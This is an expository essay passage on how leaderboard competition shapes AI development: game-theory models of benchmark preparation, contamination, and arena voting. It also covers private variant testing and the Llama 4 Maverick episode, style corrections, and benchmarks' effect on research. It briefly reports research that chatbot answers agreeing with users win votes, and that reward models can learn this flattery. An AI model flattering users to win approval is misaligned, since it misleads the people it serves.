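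Diminishing returns have the opposite effect. Once every model has had as much practice as is useful, overtaking the next model can take a lot of effort, even if the gap is tiny. Chen and colleagues rely on this in their proposed remedy, which gives every model the same practice before scoring it. The worst case is a crowded leaderboard where some models still have easy gains left.

### Comparison with the prisoner's dilemma

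People often describe this kind of competition as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side gains by acting selfishly whatever the other does, although both would do better if neither did. Suppose two developers have equally good models and first place is again worth 60 units more than second. If neither prepares, each has an even chance of coming first, so each expects 30 units on average. A developer that prepares gives up 10 units but is certain to come first if the other doesn't prepare.

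A developer that prepares alone gets 50 units and leaves its rival with nothing. If both prepare, the chances are even again and each can expect 20. Preparing is better whether the rival holds back (50 rather than 30) or prepares (20 rather than 0). Both developers therefore prepare, and each ends up 10 units worse off than if neither had.

This outcome is stable, unlike the race between A and B, where each developer's best choice depends heavily on what the other does. B's developer does best to take five steps if A's takes none, and none if A's takes 55. In the dilemma, both developers also have a reason to want a truce.

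*Gaperon* (2025), a report on a family of open English-French models, models contamination as a game of this type. Each developer chooses how much benchmark data to leave in its training data. Its payoff rises with the difference between its own contamination and its rivals' average, and falls with the harm to the model's general quality and the risk of exposure. The rivals' average affects a developer's payoff but not its best choice, so every developer chooses the same level and none gains an advantage.

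The Gaperon team faced this choice when they considered filtering test questions out of their data. Readers would be comparing their models with others whose developers had not filtered thoroughly or had kept their data secret. The team weren't sure that filtering was in their interest, so they didn't do it. Developers seldom explain these decisions so openly. The team's account concerns contamination, but developers have even less reason to avoid optimising in ways that no rule forbids.

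The prisoner's dilemma fits broad decisions that nearly every developer eventually makes the same way, such as putting instruction data into pretraining. A developer that refuses falls behind, while one that adds the data loses its advantage once its rivals do the same. The contest studied by Chen and colleagues fits competition for the last few tenths of a point, where a developer needs to know how much effort its closest rival is making.

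### Rewarding only measured work

Neither game explains which work suffers when a developer prepares for a benchmark, but an older theory from economics addresses this. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) studied workers who divide their attention among several tasks when their employer can measure only some of them.

One of their examples is a builder who remodels a house. The client can measure whether the builder finishes on time, but not courtesy or attention to detail. Suppose the builder is willing to do a reasonable amount of work for a fixed fee and doesn't mind how that work is divided. If the client adds a bonus for speed, an hour spent on speed earns more than an hour spent on detail, so the builder spends every hour on speed. If the job is worthless without some attention to detail, the client does best to pay a fixed fee with no bonus, even if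 the builder is not averse to risk.

Holmstrom and Milgrom connected this to the dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores, where critics argued that a fixed wage would be better.

An AI developer similarly has to divide its engineers' time between work that shows up in a score and work that doesn't. Suppose an engineer can spend a week either on practice tasks that raise a model's coding score or on making the model ask sensible questions when a request is vague. If customers notice only the score before they buy, the practice tasks earn the company more, even if the sensible questions would help customers more. Even a company with no competitors would favour the measured work if customers or investors rewarded it for high scores.

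Haupt and colleagues applied the theory to questions from a group of standard benchmarks, using experimental models with 4 billion parameters. Fine-tuning was the cheapest way to improve performance on about half the questions, reinforcement learning on a third, and more pretraining on only 14%. They conclude that a plain average of scores across the questions would push developers towards fine-tuning. They used ordinary cloud prices, and a leading laboratory's costs could be quite different.

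Much depends on whether the measured and unmeasured tasks compete for effort. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, rewarding one task can be more worthwhile when doing it makes the other easier. Some practice for AI agents seems to work this way, since training on command-line tasks has also improved scores in competition mathematics. Practice on lettered multiple-choice questions is less likely to help with other tasks.

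A leaderboard has no direct equivalent of the fixed wage. An employer sets a worker's pay, but the rewards for a high rank come from customers, investors and journalists, and the people who run a benchmark can't make them stop caring about rank. Of the three, Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory still best explains what developers neglect, while the two games better explain why a developer can't safely cut back alone.

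### Noise, secrecy and repeated releases

Chen and colleagues treat scores as exact and suggest that readers could interpret them as averages over random noise. But a real leaderboard ranks the results that models happen to get, including the noise, which changes the example considerably.

Suppose A and B take a test of 500 questions. If we treat their results as independent, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of about 2.4 points. Without preparation, B comes first 43.5% of the time. Five steps of preparation raise this to 51.6%. That increase is worth 4.9 units on average, but the steps cost 5, so B's developer does better not to take them.

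With 2,000 questions, chance affects scores half as much. The same five steps raise B's chance of coming first from 37.2% to 53.3%, a gain worth 9.7 units, so preparing is worthwhile again. Longer tests measure ability more precisely, but they also make a small amount of preparation more likely to be rewarded.

Haupt and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about two equally capable laboratories with noisy scores. A stable outcome in pure strategies exists only if the scores are noisy enough relative to the difference between the prizes. In that outcome, both laboratories make the same positive effort, so each still has an even chance of winning. In the simplest form of their equation, doubling the difference between the prizes doubles the effort, and doubling the noise halves it.

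Raman and colleagues remove the sudden jump in reward differently. Developers in their game earn rewards for the share of comparisons they win, so a slightly better model brings slightly more reward whether or not it overtakes a rival. A stable outcome then exists if the returns to investment diminish fast enough. Investment in their game improves real abilities, so it differs from benchmark-specific effort. But both results show that competition can reach a stable outcome while developers continue to spend, which Chen and colleagues' theorem rules out for their game.

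Real developers also don't know exactly how good their rivals' models are, and may learn a rival's score only on the day of release. If B's developer thinks A could announce anything from 81 to 84, it can't be sure of winning if it stops at 82.1. Each extra step slightly raises its chance of coming first, much as it does with a noisy test. A cautious developer could therefore prepare more than it needs to, while one that is probably far behind could decide to save its money.

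The game has only one round, whereas companies release new models every few months. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and defend their approach as a baseline for whether the incentives can ever settle. The least realistic part of the cycle is the end, where both developers drop their preparation. They can't get back the money they have spent, and they can reuse the practice tasks they built for one model on the next, so the same preparation costs less the second time. Preparation should therefore build up from one release to the next, and the comparison of 56 older and newer models fits that pattern better than it fits a repeating cycle.

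Two developers that expect to compete for years could in principle keep a truce. Each would hold back from optimising for the leaderboard as long as the other did, and start again if the other broke the agreement. But each would need to know whether the other was keeping to it, which is hard while companies keep their training data secret.

### Reputation and staying away

The game in *Gaperon* includes a penalty for being found out, which deters heavy contamination but can leave a small amount profitable. Suppose full contamination would be worth 10 units before any penalty, exposure loses the developer 50, and the chance of exposure is the square of the level of contamination. At a level of 10%, the developer gains 1 unit and has a 1% chance of losing 50, so it comes out half a unit ahead on average. At 20% it breaks even, and above that it loses.

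A fixed penalty of more than half a unit for any amount of contamination would keep this developer's data clean. The Gaperon team doubt that current methods can identify mild contamination with much confidence, so they think some contamination is probably still worthwhile for developers.

Optimising within a benchmark's rules is less likely to cause a scandal than breaking them, though people may still object to how a company presents the result. In 2025, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick ranked high in an arena, but the version that earned the rank was an experimental one tuned for conversation, not the one developers could use. Meta's own materials mentioned the difference, but the blog post *If the Benchmark Model Is Different, the Benchmark Is Lying* (2026) still called it "the whole scam". One angry post isn't enough to show how many customers Meta lost, but it does suggest that disclosure in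 the small print offers limited protection.

In Chen and colleagues' game, developers cannot opt out of the ranking. A real company can leave a benchmark out of its launch announcement, but outsiders may test the model anyway, as Vals AI continued to do after OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified.

In the example, B's developer expects only the reward for second place from the race, so it would lose nothing by staying away if customers still thought its model was second best. But if customers assume that a missing score is a bad one, as they may, B's developer has to publish, and so does every developer whose model is better than customers would assume without a score. A company can probably leave a benchmark more safely when it has a reason that customers accept, such as an audit showing that the test is faulty, or when its main rivals leave at the same time.

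## What changes when the ranking comes from users' votes?

In an arena, users type whatever they like and vote on the replies, so there are no fixed questions and answers for engineers to audit, as there are in a benchmark such as SWE-bench Verified. The best-known arena began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. It was later renamed LMArena and is now a company called Arena.

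Developers can't train on an arena's test set, because users write the questions after the model is finished and there is no answer key to leak. They can still prepare a model for the questions users tend to ask and the answers they tend to like. They can also enter several models, which makes it more likely that one will rank highly by luck.

### From votes to ratings

Simply counting wins would favour a model that happened to meet weak opponents. Arena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952. It gives each AI model a rating *R* and assumes that model *i* beats model *j* with probability

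P(*i* beats *j*) = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((*R*ⱼ − *R*ᵢ)/400))

A computer then finds the ratings that make the recorded votes most probable. Suppose model A beats model B in 64 of 100 votes, and B beats model C in 64 of 100. The method puts A 100 points above B and B 100 points above C. It also predicts that A would beat C 76% of the time, although no user has compared the two.

Gaps near the top are much smaller than 100 points. Hays and colleagues reported that the first-ranked model had a 58% win rate against the twentieth, which corresponds to a gap of 56 points, or about 3 points per place. With 1,200 votes against evenly matched opponents, a rating has a standard error of about 10 points. Arena (2026) requires at least 1,000 votes before it lists a model, and typically collects more, but a newly listed model can still be several places too high or too low by chance.

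### Private tests before Llama 4

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, April 2025) is the most detailed criticism of the arena. (Shivalika Singh is not the Singh who led the contamination study of 13 benchmarks.) Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, which enters its own models in the arena. They began to investigate after noticing that one of these models appeared in fewer comparisons than closed models did. Cohere therefore had an interest in the outcome, which the researchers disclosed.

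"The Leaderboard Illusion" combined several sources covering 2 million comparisons, 243 models and 42 developers. To find unreleased models, the researchers collected about 5,800 comparisons from Chatbot Arena between January and March 2025 and asked the unnamed models who had made them. They attributed 27 private variants to Meta, all tested in the month before it released Llama 4, and 10 to Google. They found none from academic laboratories. Meta had another 16 on the arena's separate leaderboard for models that interpret images.

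These counts are approximate, since a model can be wrong about who made it. The sample also coincided with Meta's preparations for a launch, so other companies may have tested as heavily at other times. In November 2024, for example, a Gemini model from Google took first place on the 14th, an OpenAI model overtook it on the 20th, and a different Gemini model took the lead on the 21st. Singh and colleagues think Google probably could not have done this without testing several variants at once.

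The arena published scores only for models that developers went on to release, so a developer could test many variants and release the one that scored best without the public seeing the other scores.

### How much luck adds

Suppose a developer tests 27 equally good variants, each with a true rating of 1300, and the rating errors have a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest of 27 draws from a bell curve is, on average, about two standard deviations above the mean. The top variant will therefore score about 1320, although it is no better than the rest. With 3 points between places, the extra 20 points raise it nearly seven places.

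| Equally good variants tested | Average overstatement of the best score |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 points |
| 2 | 6 points |
| 3 | 8 points |
| 10 | 15 points |
| 27 | 20 points |
| 50 | 22 points |

Singh and colleagues suggested limiting each developer to three private variants at a time. This would still leave an overstatement of about 8 points in this example, because the first few variants add the most to it. They also wanted the arena to publish every variant's score permanently, so readers could see how many variants a developer had tested to get a result.

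To measure the effect on the real arena, the researchers entered two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B model. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them. They also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the confidence intervals of the identical copies overlapped, so the gap was ordinary statistical noise. This is correct but doesn't answer the complaint, because a developer that can choose between two noisy scores will choose the higher one, and the leaderboard sorted models by score.

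LMArena's operators had a better case against the study's simulation. Singh and colleagues report a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants but only about 50 from 20, which is hard to reconcile. The operators objected that the researchers had chosen the spread of scores arbitrarily, and estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The calculation used for the table gives about 14 points in that case, so the operators' figure is plausible and 100 points is not.

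The operators also pointed out that new votes dilute the error. If 1,200 private votes overstate a rating by 20 points, 1,200 new votes cut the overstatement to 10 points, and 10,800 new votes cut it to 2. Discarding the private votes at release would remove the error immediately.

New votes remove only part of the advantage of private testing, because variants also differ in how much voters like them. Suppose the variants' true ratings have a standard deviation of 15 points, on top of the 10 points of error. The highest-scoring of 27 variants will then score about 36 points above the average variant, of which about 25 points are real and 11 are luck. LMArena considers the real part a benefit, since the arena has helped the developer find its best model. That is fair if voters' preferences are a good guide to usefulness, but otherwise the variant that does best in the arena may not be the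 most useful one.

### Who receives the users' questions

An arena sends each question to the developers whose models answer it, so a developer whose models appear more often learns more about what voters ask. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the arena's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with downloadable weights but undisclosed training data or code received 29.7% between them, and 41 fully open models 8.9%. On some days, a single OpenAI or Google model appeared in up to 34% of comparisons, while the highest figure for the start-up Reka was 3.3%.

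LMArena replied that open models' true share was 40.9%, and accused the researchers of leaving out models such as Llama. But the researchers' two figures for open models add up to 38.6%, so the disagreement is mostly about which models to call open. LMArena acknowledged showing the best models more often, which it said was to give users a better experience.

The questions are useful because some of them recur. Of the questions Cohere received through the arena in December 2024, 7.3% came up again word for word in January. The arena's users also have particular interests. In one released set of 33,000 conversations, dozens of questions were about *Star Trek* and none mentioned Chaucer.

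The researchers tested the value of this data by fine-tuning a Cohere model with 7 billion parameters on three mixtures. Arena conversations made up 0%, 30% or 70% of the examples, and Cohere's usual training data made up the rest. They compared each version's answers with those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 difficult questions taken from the arena.

| Share of arena data | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
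| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The gain of "up to 112%" in the study's abstract is the relative increase in the ArenaHard win rate, which rose 26.4 percentage points, from 23.5% to 49.9%. GPT-4o judged the answers instead of human voters, and the figure isn't a gain in arena rating. LMArena was right to object to reading it as a result about the arena itself.

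The experiment is still informative. ArenaHard came from the arena's own team, and its rankings had closely matched the arena's. But that match could weaken once developers train models specifically on arena data. Singh and colleagues take the flat MMLU scores as a sign that the gains were specific to the arena. MMLU is a poor test of that, since a model can get much better at conversation without learning more college chemistry. A better comparison would have used conversations from people who don't use the arena.

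The study also criticised how the arena retired older models. The arena listed 47 as retired, but another 205 had almost stopped appearing in comparisons. This can distort the ratings of the models that remain, because the Bradley-Terry model assumes that the kind of question stays the same. The researchers simulated four models while the questions gradually shifted from one type to another, and found that retiring one model halfway through changed the final ranking of the others. The arena's questions have shifted similarly, with the share in languages other than English rising from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025.

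### Llama 4 Maverick

Meta released Llama 4 Maverick on 5 April 2025 and announced an arena score of 1417, enough for second place. The score came from an "experimental chat version" tuned for conversation, as Meta disclosed in the small print, and not from the downloadable model. *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta* reports that users were confused because they found Maverick worse than models ranked below it.

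Within days, the arena's operators wrote on X that "Meta's interpretation of our policy did not match what we expect from model providers", and that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to voters. They published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's comparisons and added the downloadable version to the arena. A Meta spokesperson told The Verge that the company experiments with all kinds of custom variants. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led generative AI at Meta, denied a separate rumour that the company had trained Llama 4 on test sets.

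The downloadable version entered the ranking in 32nd place. In January 2026 Yann LeCun, who had recently left as Meta's chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the Llama 4 results had been "fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. LeCun had worked in Meta's research division and did not lead the Llama 4 team, but his remark fits what was already public about the arena entry.

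Meta's private tests broke no rule. LMArena had published a policy on unreleased models in March 2024, and said that any developer could submit as many variants as its system could handle. Singh and colleagues objected that only a few developers seemed to know this. Both accounts may be true, because LMArena did not promise to state explicitly that everyone could test several variants until after the dispute. Keeping the other variants' scores private also fit the policy.

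The experimental version's place on the leaderboard is harder to defend. LMArena said it had always published results only for publicly available models, and the public could not download this one. By that standard LMArena should not have published the score, so it shares the blame with Meta. Meta's announcement was literally accurate, but it suggested that the downloadable model had earned the experimental version's score.

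### The arena's current rules and income

Arena's rules of 30 April 2026 address the Maverick problem. A developer that wants a score before its model is generally available must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release, and must release it within two weeks of the score. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can retest it.

A score that includes votes from before release is now labelled preliminary until the model has enough new votes. LMArena had planned to apply such a label only when a developer had tested more than 10 variants in parallel, and to remove it after 2,000 new votes. The current rules don't state a number of variants or votes. Arena also keeps a public list of retired models and gives each model a rank spread, which shows the best and worst places consistent with the statistical uncertainty.

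The rules do not include the study's two main recommendations. Developers may still test several private variants, limited only by Arena's capacity, and may withdraw them without publishing a score. Arena also gives developers the conversations from these tests to help them improve their models. By contrast, once Arena starts testing a public model, nobody can stop the test, and Arena will publish the score.

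These choices now affect Arena's income. In September 2025 it began selling detailed evaluations to AI developers and other companies, and by June 2026 these sales were bringing in revenue at a rate of $100 million a year, according to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses, just became a 100 million dollar business* (2026). The research firm Sacra says customers pay according to the volume of evaluation campaigns, votes and questions. In October 2026 Arena raised $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, in a round led by Lightspeed Venture Partners and Khosla Ventures, as *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) reports.

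Arena has a conflict of interest, which TechCrunch summarised in a March 2026 headline: *The leaderboard "you can't game," funded by the companies it ranks*. This matters even if Arena doesn't favour paying customers, because if developers pay for their private tests, a strict limit on variants would reduce its revenue. Arena has published its ranking code and some of its data, so outsiders can check the calculation, but they can't see the scores of variants that developers withdrew.

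### Submitting near-copies

A developer can benefit from luck even if it releases every model it tests. Hays and colleagues studied what happens when developers enter several identical or nearly identical models and benefit from whichever ranks highest. Suppose ten developers have equally good models. If each enters one, every developer has a 10% chance of coming first. If one developer enters five copies instead, it has 5 of the 14 entries, and its chance rises to 36%.

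Entering a copy of a model gives its developer another random draw of votes, which always helps. It also gives every model a new opponent, which may slightly help or harm the developer's original entry. Hays and colleagues proved that, with enough models and votes, the benefit of the extra draw outweighs any harm from the new opponent for any model with a real but uncertain chance of winning a ranking its developer cares about. That ranking could cover all models, only cheap ones, or only those with downloadable weights.

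They estimated the size of the benefit by simulation, treating Arena's published ratings on 1 January 2026 as the models' true abilities. One extra copy raised some models by about eight places on average in the rankings for programming, expert questions and longer conversations, which had fewer than 30 votes for each pair of models. The benefit was much smaller in the main text ranking, which had more votes per pair. The very best and very worst models gained almost nothing in any ranking.

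Developers may get some of this advantage without planning it. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* lists entries with names such as gemini-4-argon-high and gpt-6.1-sol-max, which suggest particular settings of a model. Customers may want to compare the speed and cost of different settings, so a company has good reasons to list more than one, even though this gives it several closely related entries.

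Hays and colleagues propose a rule called You-Rank-We-Rank. Each developer must rank its own models, and no model can score higher than any model its developer ranked above it. If Cohere had ranked its two identical copies in advance and put the copy that scored 1052 first, the rule would have lowered the other's score from 1069 to 1052. Cohere would have kept the 1069 only if it had ranked that copy first. Because it couldn't have known which copy would be luckier, entering two would have given it no better chance of a high score than entering one.

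In the simulations, copies gained almost nothing under this rule. The overall ranking also became more accurate, because developers usually know something about which of their models is better. The rule still helped when developers' rankings contained moderate errors, but very poor rankings produced worse results than the current method. A modified version avoids some of this harm by applying the developer's ranking only where the models' confidence intervals overlap.

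Developers could still misreport which of their models is better. Suppose a company has a strong closed model and a slightly weaker open one, and cares most about winning the ranking of open models. If it ranks the closed model first, as it should, an unlucky score for that model will also bring down the open one, so the company has a reason to rank the open model first. Applying the rule separately within each ranking removes this incentive, but two open models could then appear in one order among open models and in the opposite order overall.

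A more practical weakness is that models arrive one at a time. A developer could enter a copy, look at its score, then enter another copy and rank it above the first, repeating this until one scored well by chance. Hays and colleagues leave this problem to future work. The rule also doesn't require anyone to publish the results of private tests, and it isn't part of Arena's April 2026 rules.

### What voters reward

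Even a perfectly measured rating shows only what voters prefer. People often ask a chatbot a question because they don't know the answer, so they may not notice a mistake in a confident reply. The Decoder reported that Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, found Claude 3.5 to be among the best models for everyday use at a time when it ranked much lower in the arena, while some small models with little knowledge of the world ranked near the top. This is one expert's experience, but it resembles users' complaints about Maverick.

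The arena's operators found early on that presentation affects votes. In August 2024 LMSYS (2024), the research group that then ran the arena, introduced a correction for the length of an answer and the number of headings, bold phrases and lists in it. Length had by far the largest effect on votes. After the correction, small models such as GPT-4o mini fell in the ranking and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose.

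The correction adds these features to the Bradley-Terry calculation, so that the difference in length between two answers can help explain a vote. Suppose the longer answer wins 56% of the time when two models are otherwise equal. A model that always writes more than its opponents would then gain about 42 points from length, enough to climb 14 places near the top if places are 3 points apart. The correction estimates this effect from all the votes and removes it from the ratings.

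Correcting the votes for features such as length can remove too much or too little. A long answer may win because it contains a step that the short one leaves out, and the correction then penalises a real improvement. A developer that knows which features the correction covers can also optimise for others, such as a warmer tone. Arena's researchers noticed that newer models had become more emotionally expressive and developed a further correction for sentiment.

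The original correction, which covered only length and formatting, probably left much of the experimental Maverick's advantage in place. When that version was second overall, it ranked fifth after the correction. The downloadable version later entered in 32nd place. The two versions may have differed in more than style, but the operators' early analysis of the released comparisons found that style and tone had been important.

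Flattery is harder to correct for because it depends on what the user believes. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, analysed people's choices between pairs of chatbot answers and found that agreement with the user's views was one of the best predictors of which answer people chose. These choices came from data used to train chatbots, not from the arena, but arena users make the same kind of choice. A program that counted flattery would have to judge whether the model agreed because the user was right, which is much harder than counting words.

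Arena has also begun to rank models without collecting new votes. Its AutoEvals service, which Arena's *Product Changelog* (2026) dates to July 2026, scores answers with reward models, which are programs trained on millions of past votes to predict which answer people will prefer. This is presumably faster than waiting for users to vote, but a reward model can learn voters' bias toward long or flattering answers. It also stays the same until someone retrains it, so developers who can test against it repeatedly have a fixed target again.

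## How does leaderboard competition shape what gets researched?

A fixed benchmark lets a company optimise its models for the test, but it also lets researchers who have never met compare their work. Defenders of leaderboards think this comparison is a large part of why AI has progressed so quickly. Critics reply that people choose which problems to work on to fit the benchmarks, and that some of the problems they neglect matter more.

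### What a shared test gives a field

Language technology was once a small field. In *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023), a study based on interviews with language researchers, senior academics remember conferences where everybody knew each other and DARPA money that came with no required results. Colleagues judged a system by how much its demonstration astonished them. Then statistical methods attracted many newcomers, and benchmarks spread in the late 1990s and early 2000s. Some interviewees thought the field needed benchmarks because people could no longer follow its progress through acquaintances.

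A score also saves readers effort. In a 2022 AIhub interview, *The life of a dataset in machine learning research*, the sociologist Bernard Koch estimated that for some tasks perhaps five graduate students can read a paper and its code closely enough to judge the contribution. Anyone can see where the paper ranks on a benchmark. Koch thinks this let the field rely less on peer review and move faster. *Challenges and Opportunities in NLP Benchmarking* quotes the language researcher Aravind Joshi, who compared colleagues working without benchmarks to astronomers who want to see the stars but refuse to build telescopes.

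In *Data Science at the Singularity*, the statistician David Donoho (2023) attributes the pace of AI progress to three practices that matured together: sharing data, sharing code that others can run, and holding open challenges with a scoring rule and a public leaderboard. A researcher who hears of a new record can download the data and code, reproduce the result within minutes, change one thing and submit the new version. If it scores higher, everyone else can start from it the next day.

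Donoho argues that progress slows if any of the three is missing. Without a challenge, nobody has defined what counts as an improvement. Without shared code, as in the million-dollar Netflix contest of 2009, people learn who won but can't build on the winning method.

Leaderboards can also help outsiders, because a score doesn't depend on who submitted the entry. Since 1994, entrants in a contest called CASP have tried to predict the shape of a protein from its sequence. DeepMind, then known mainly for programs that played games, entered and won, and its work on proteins later earned a Nobel Prize. Donoho is less impressed and stresses the overwhelming computing power the company used. Even in an open contest, some entrants may have no chance of winning without similar resources.

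Hardt defends benchmarks while accepting nearly all the criticisms of them, including that they narrow research and favour large technology companies. He argues that competing on benchmarks has been the main way machine learning advances, so anyone who accepts that the advances are real must accept that benchmarks have in some sense worked. One of his examples is CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny pictures in ten classes, such as frogs and trucks, on which more than 15,000 papers have reported results. Researchers later found that popular models rank in largely the same order on CIFAR-10 as on ImageNet, so someone with a modest computer could find a good design on CIFAR-10 before scaling it up.

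Neither argument fully covers today's commercial leaderboards. The companies at the top publish scores but usually keep their code private. Donoho warned that in such contests the winning method may be a set of random tweaks that happened to score well, and nobody else can inspect it. Hardt acknowledges that the success of benchmarks is an observation made in hindsight. That observation can't show whether a field that also rewarded other kinds of work would have made more progress.

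### Small gains on familiar ground

Machine learning researchers judge a new algorithm largely by whether it beats the best published score. *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, borrowing Hardt's phrase, calls this convention the field's "iron rule". It makes some research much riskier for a researcher's career than for the field.

Suppose a doctoral student can either tune the current best method or try a new design. Tuning has an 80% chance of setting a record by 0.2 points. The new design will start 6 points behind, but it has a 10% chance of being 15 points ahead after years of further work. On average, the new design gains the field 1.5 points and tuning only 0.16, but tuning is far more likely to produce a record before the student's funding runs out.

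Koch and Peterson argue that under these conditions "the safest research choice becomes incrementally advancing proven methods". Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025) report in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* that Koch and Peterson also think benchmarks helped to eliminate several rivals to deep learning after about 2014. Deep learning improves reliably with more data and computing power, so it suits contests judged only by score.

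Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026) argue in a position paper, *There Are Futures That Benchmark-Driven AI Cannot See*, that a new approach has to compete with methods that already have years of tuning, software and hardware behind them. They quote Benjamin Recht's reply to Donoho, which compares machine learning to a vast genetic algorithm that moves only towards goals it can approach in small steps.

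One worry is that leaderboard competition leads researchers to abandon ideas that could later prove useful for something else. Biologists call such a change of use exaptation. Some jaw bones in the ancestors of mammals, for example, became part of the ear. An idea can be put to a second use only if somebody keeps working on it while it looks uncompetitive. Researchers had tried neural networks for translation by 1997, but statistical methods dominated the benchmarks until around 2014.

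This history is hard to interpret. Neural translation may have lost out in the 1990s simply because computers were too slow, and it beat other methods on the benchmarks soon after it began to work. Another of their examples is the 2014 paper that introduced generative adversarial networks, a method of training image generators. Its authors did not claim to beat existing methods, and one reviewer doubted that it was strong enough. The conference accepted it anyway, and it became one of the most cited papers in the field. These examples are also all ideas that eventually succeeded, so they don't show how many good ideas were abandoned.

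Donoho, who supports leaderboards, points to later research showing that a different design, which needed less computing power and was easier to explain, could have matched the neural network that won the ImageNet contest in 2012. He suggests that if someone had entered it, it might have attracted the investment that followed. Even if ImageNet compared that year's entries correctly, the one win directed money and talent for a decade.

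### Concentration on a few datasets, 2015 to 2020

*Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (Koch, Denton and colleagues, 2021) measured how narrow the field's choice of tests had become. The study sorted 43,140 papers from 2015 to 2020 into 137 communities, each working on one task, such as recognising faces. It then calculated a Gini index, a measure of inequality, for each community's use of datasets. The index is 0 if ten datasets each appear in ten papers, and 0.81 if one appears in 91 papers and the other nine in one each.

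Dataset use became more concentrated over the period. On average, researchers borrowed datasets from other tasks 53% of the time, even though their own communities had created datasets for the task at hand. Datasets from twelve institutions accounted for more than half of all use. Koch told AIhub that part of the reason may be social, because a paper gains legitimacy by using a dataset that everyone recognises, even if a lesser-known one would suit the problem better.

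Researchers can keep using a dataset out of habit even when they have good reason to stop. In face recognition, eight datasets accounted for 72.3% of use, according to Koch's 2023 summary of the study. The creators of two popular ones had withdrawn them because they contained people's faces without consent, but publicised the withdrawals poorly, and researchers kept using the data long afterwards.

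The study measured a risk, and Koch stresses that it did not test whether research had suffered. Some concentration on shared datasets is necessary, because a score means little if nobody else reports one on the same data. The trend toward concentration was also much weaker in language research, which went on to produce today's chatbots.

There is little newer evidence of this kind. Lotfi and colleagues cite a 2026 study of 60 language model benchmarks, which found that saturation had become normal and that researchers tend to respond by building another benchmark. They also cite an analysis of 41 million papers as confirmation that research is narrowing, but by their own description it concerns scientists who use AI tools, not researchers competing on benchmarks.

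### 231 benchmarks in a year of announcements

Companies now publish many of the most quoted scores in press releases and blog posts. In *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) studied 139 models released in 2025 by 11 prominent developers, four of them Chinese. They recorded by hand every benchmark mentioned in each model's main announcement. Of these releases, 112 mentioned at least one benchmark, and together they mentioned 231 different ones.

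Developers reported far fewer benchmarks in common than one would expect if they were competing on a few leaderboards. Only one developer reported results for 146 of the benchmarks (63.2%), and 89 (38.5%) appeared in a single release. The most common benchmark, the 2025 AIME mathematics contest, appeared in 46.8% of the announcements analysed, the tenth most common in 24.5% and the fifteenth in 16.0%. Someone comparing two new models could easily find only a handful of benchmarks reported for both.

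Mathematics dominates the popular benchmarks. The researchers class 10 of the top 15 as at least partly tests of mathematics. (Their headline figure of 41.7% is the share of mathematics among all the subject labels they assigned, and one benchmark can have several labels.) That count is generous because it includes GPQA Diamond, a subset of GPQA whose questions are all in physics, chemistry and biology by the study's own breakdown. But four of the 15 contain only mathematics. Even the five leading tests of general knowledge and reasoning together have 4,395 mathematics questions and only 1,329 on art and design.

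Mathematics is popular partly because it is easy to grade. Every AIME answer is a whole number, which a program can check at once, whereas judging an essay takes a skilled reader and a lot of time. OpenAI's model solved open problems in October 2026, which shows that the emphasis on mathematics has also produced real ability. But developers gave up whatever the same people and computers would have achieved in subjects that are harder to grade, and nobody can observe what that would have been.

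During 2025, announcements gave less prominence to mathematics, coding and general reasoning, and more to tasks for agents. All 12 benchmarks that the researchers classed as tests of strategic planning dated from that year.

Criticism of a test seems to have had little effect on its use. Developers apparently find it hard to give up a flawed test that their rivals still report. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse reported that published evidence directly contradicted the answers to about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. More than 60% of the year's mentions of the benchmark came after that report, although less than half the year remained.

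### Developers who write their own tests

More benchmark authors now work in industry than in academia. Across the whole dataset, 43.9% worked in industry and 39.0% in academia. For benchmarks published in 2025, the figures were 49.3% and 33.0%, and for the 2025 benchmarks that Western developers used, they were 64.5% and 27.9%. These percentages count people, so a benchmark with hundreds of authors affects them far more than one with three. Industry here includes companies that don't build models.

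Baack and colleagues found 36 benchmarks that a developer had at least partly created and then used to evaluate one of its own models. OpenAI alone highlighted 10 of its own. Nineteen of the 36 were new in 2025. In the 1980s, by contrast, a graduate student named David Aha gave machine learning a widely used collection of test data by putting it on a public server, as Hardt and Recht recount in *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021).

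Developers have good reasons to write their own tests. They know what customers ask for, they can pay experts, and existing benchmarks may not cover a new ability. Others can also adopt a company's test, as they did with SWE-bench Verified after OpenAI published it. If others adopt a developer's hard test of medical advice, for example, research may broaden.

A developer can choose which benchmarks to report after seeing the results. Suppose two equally good models from different companies are tested on 20 benchmarks, and each comes first on 10 by chance. If each company announces only the 10 its model won, both announcements are accurate, but each suggests that the company leads the field. A somewhat weaker model that won only six would still give its developer enough results for a respectable table.

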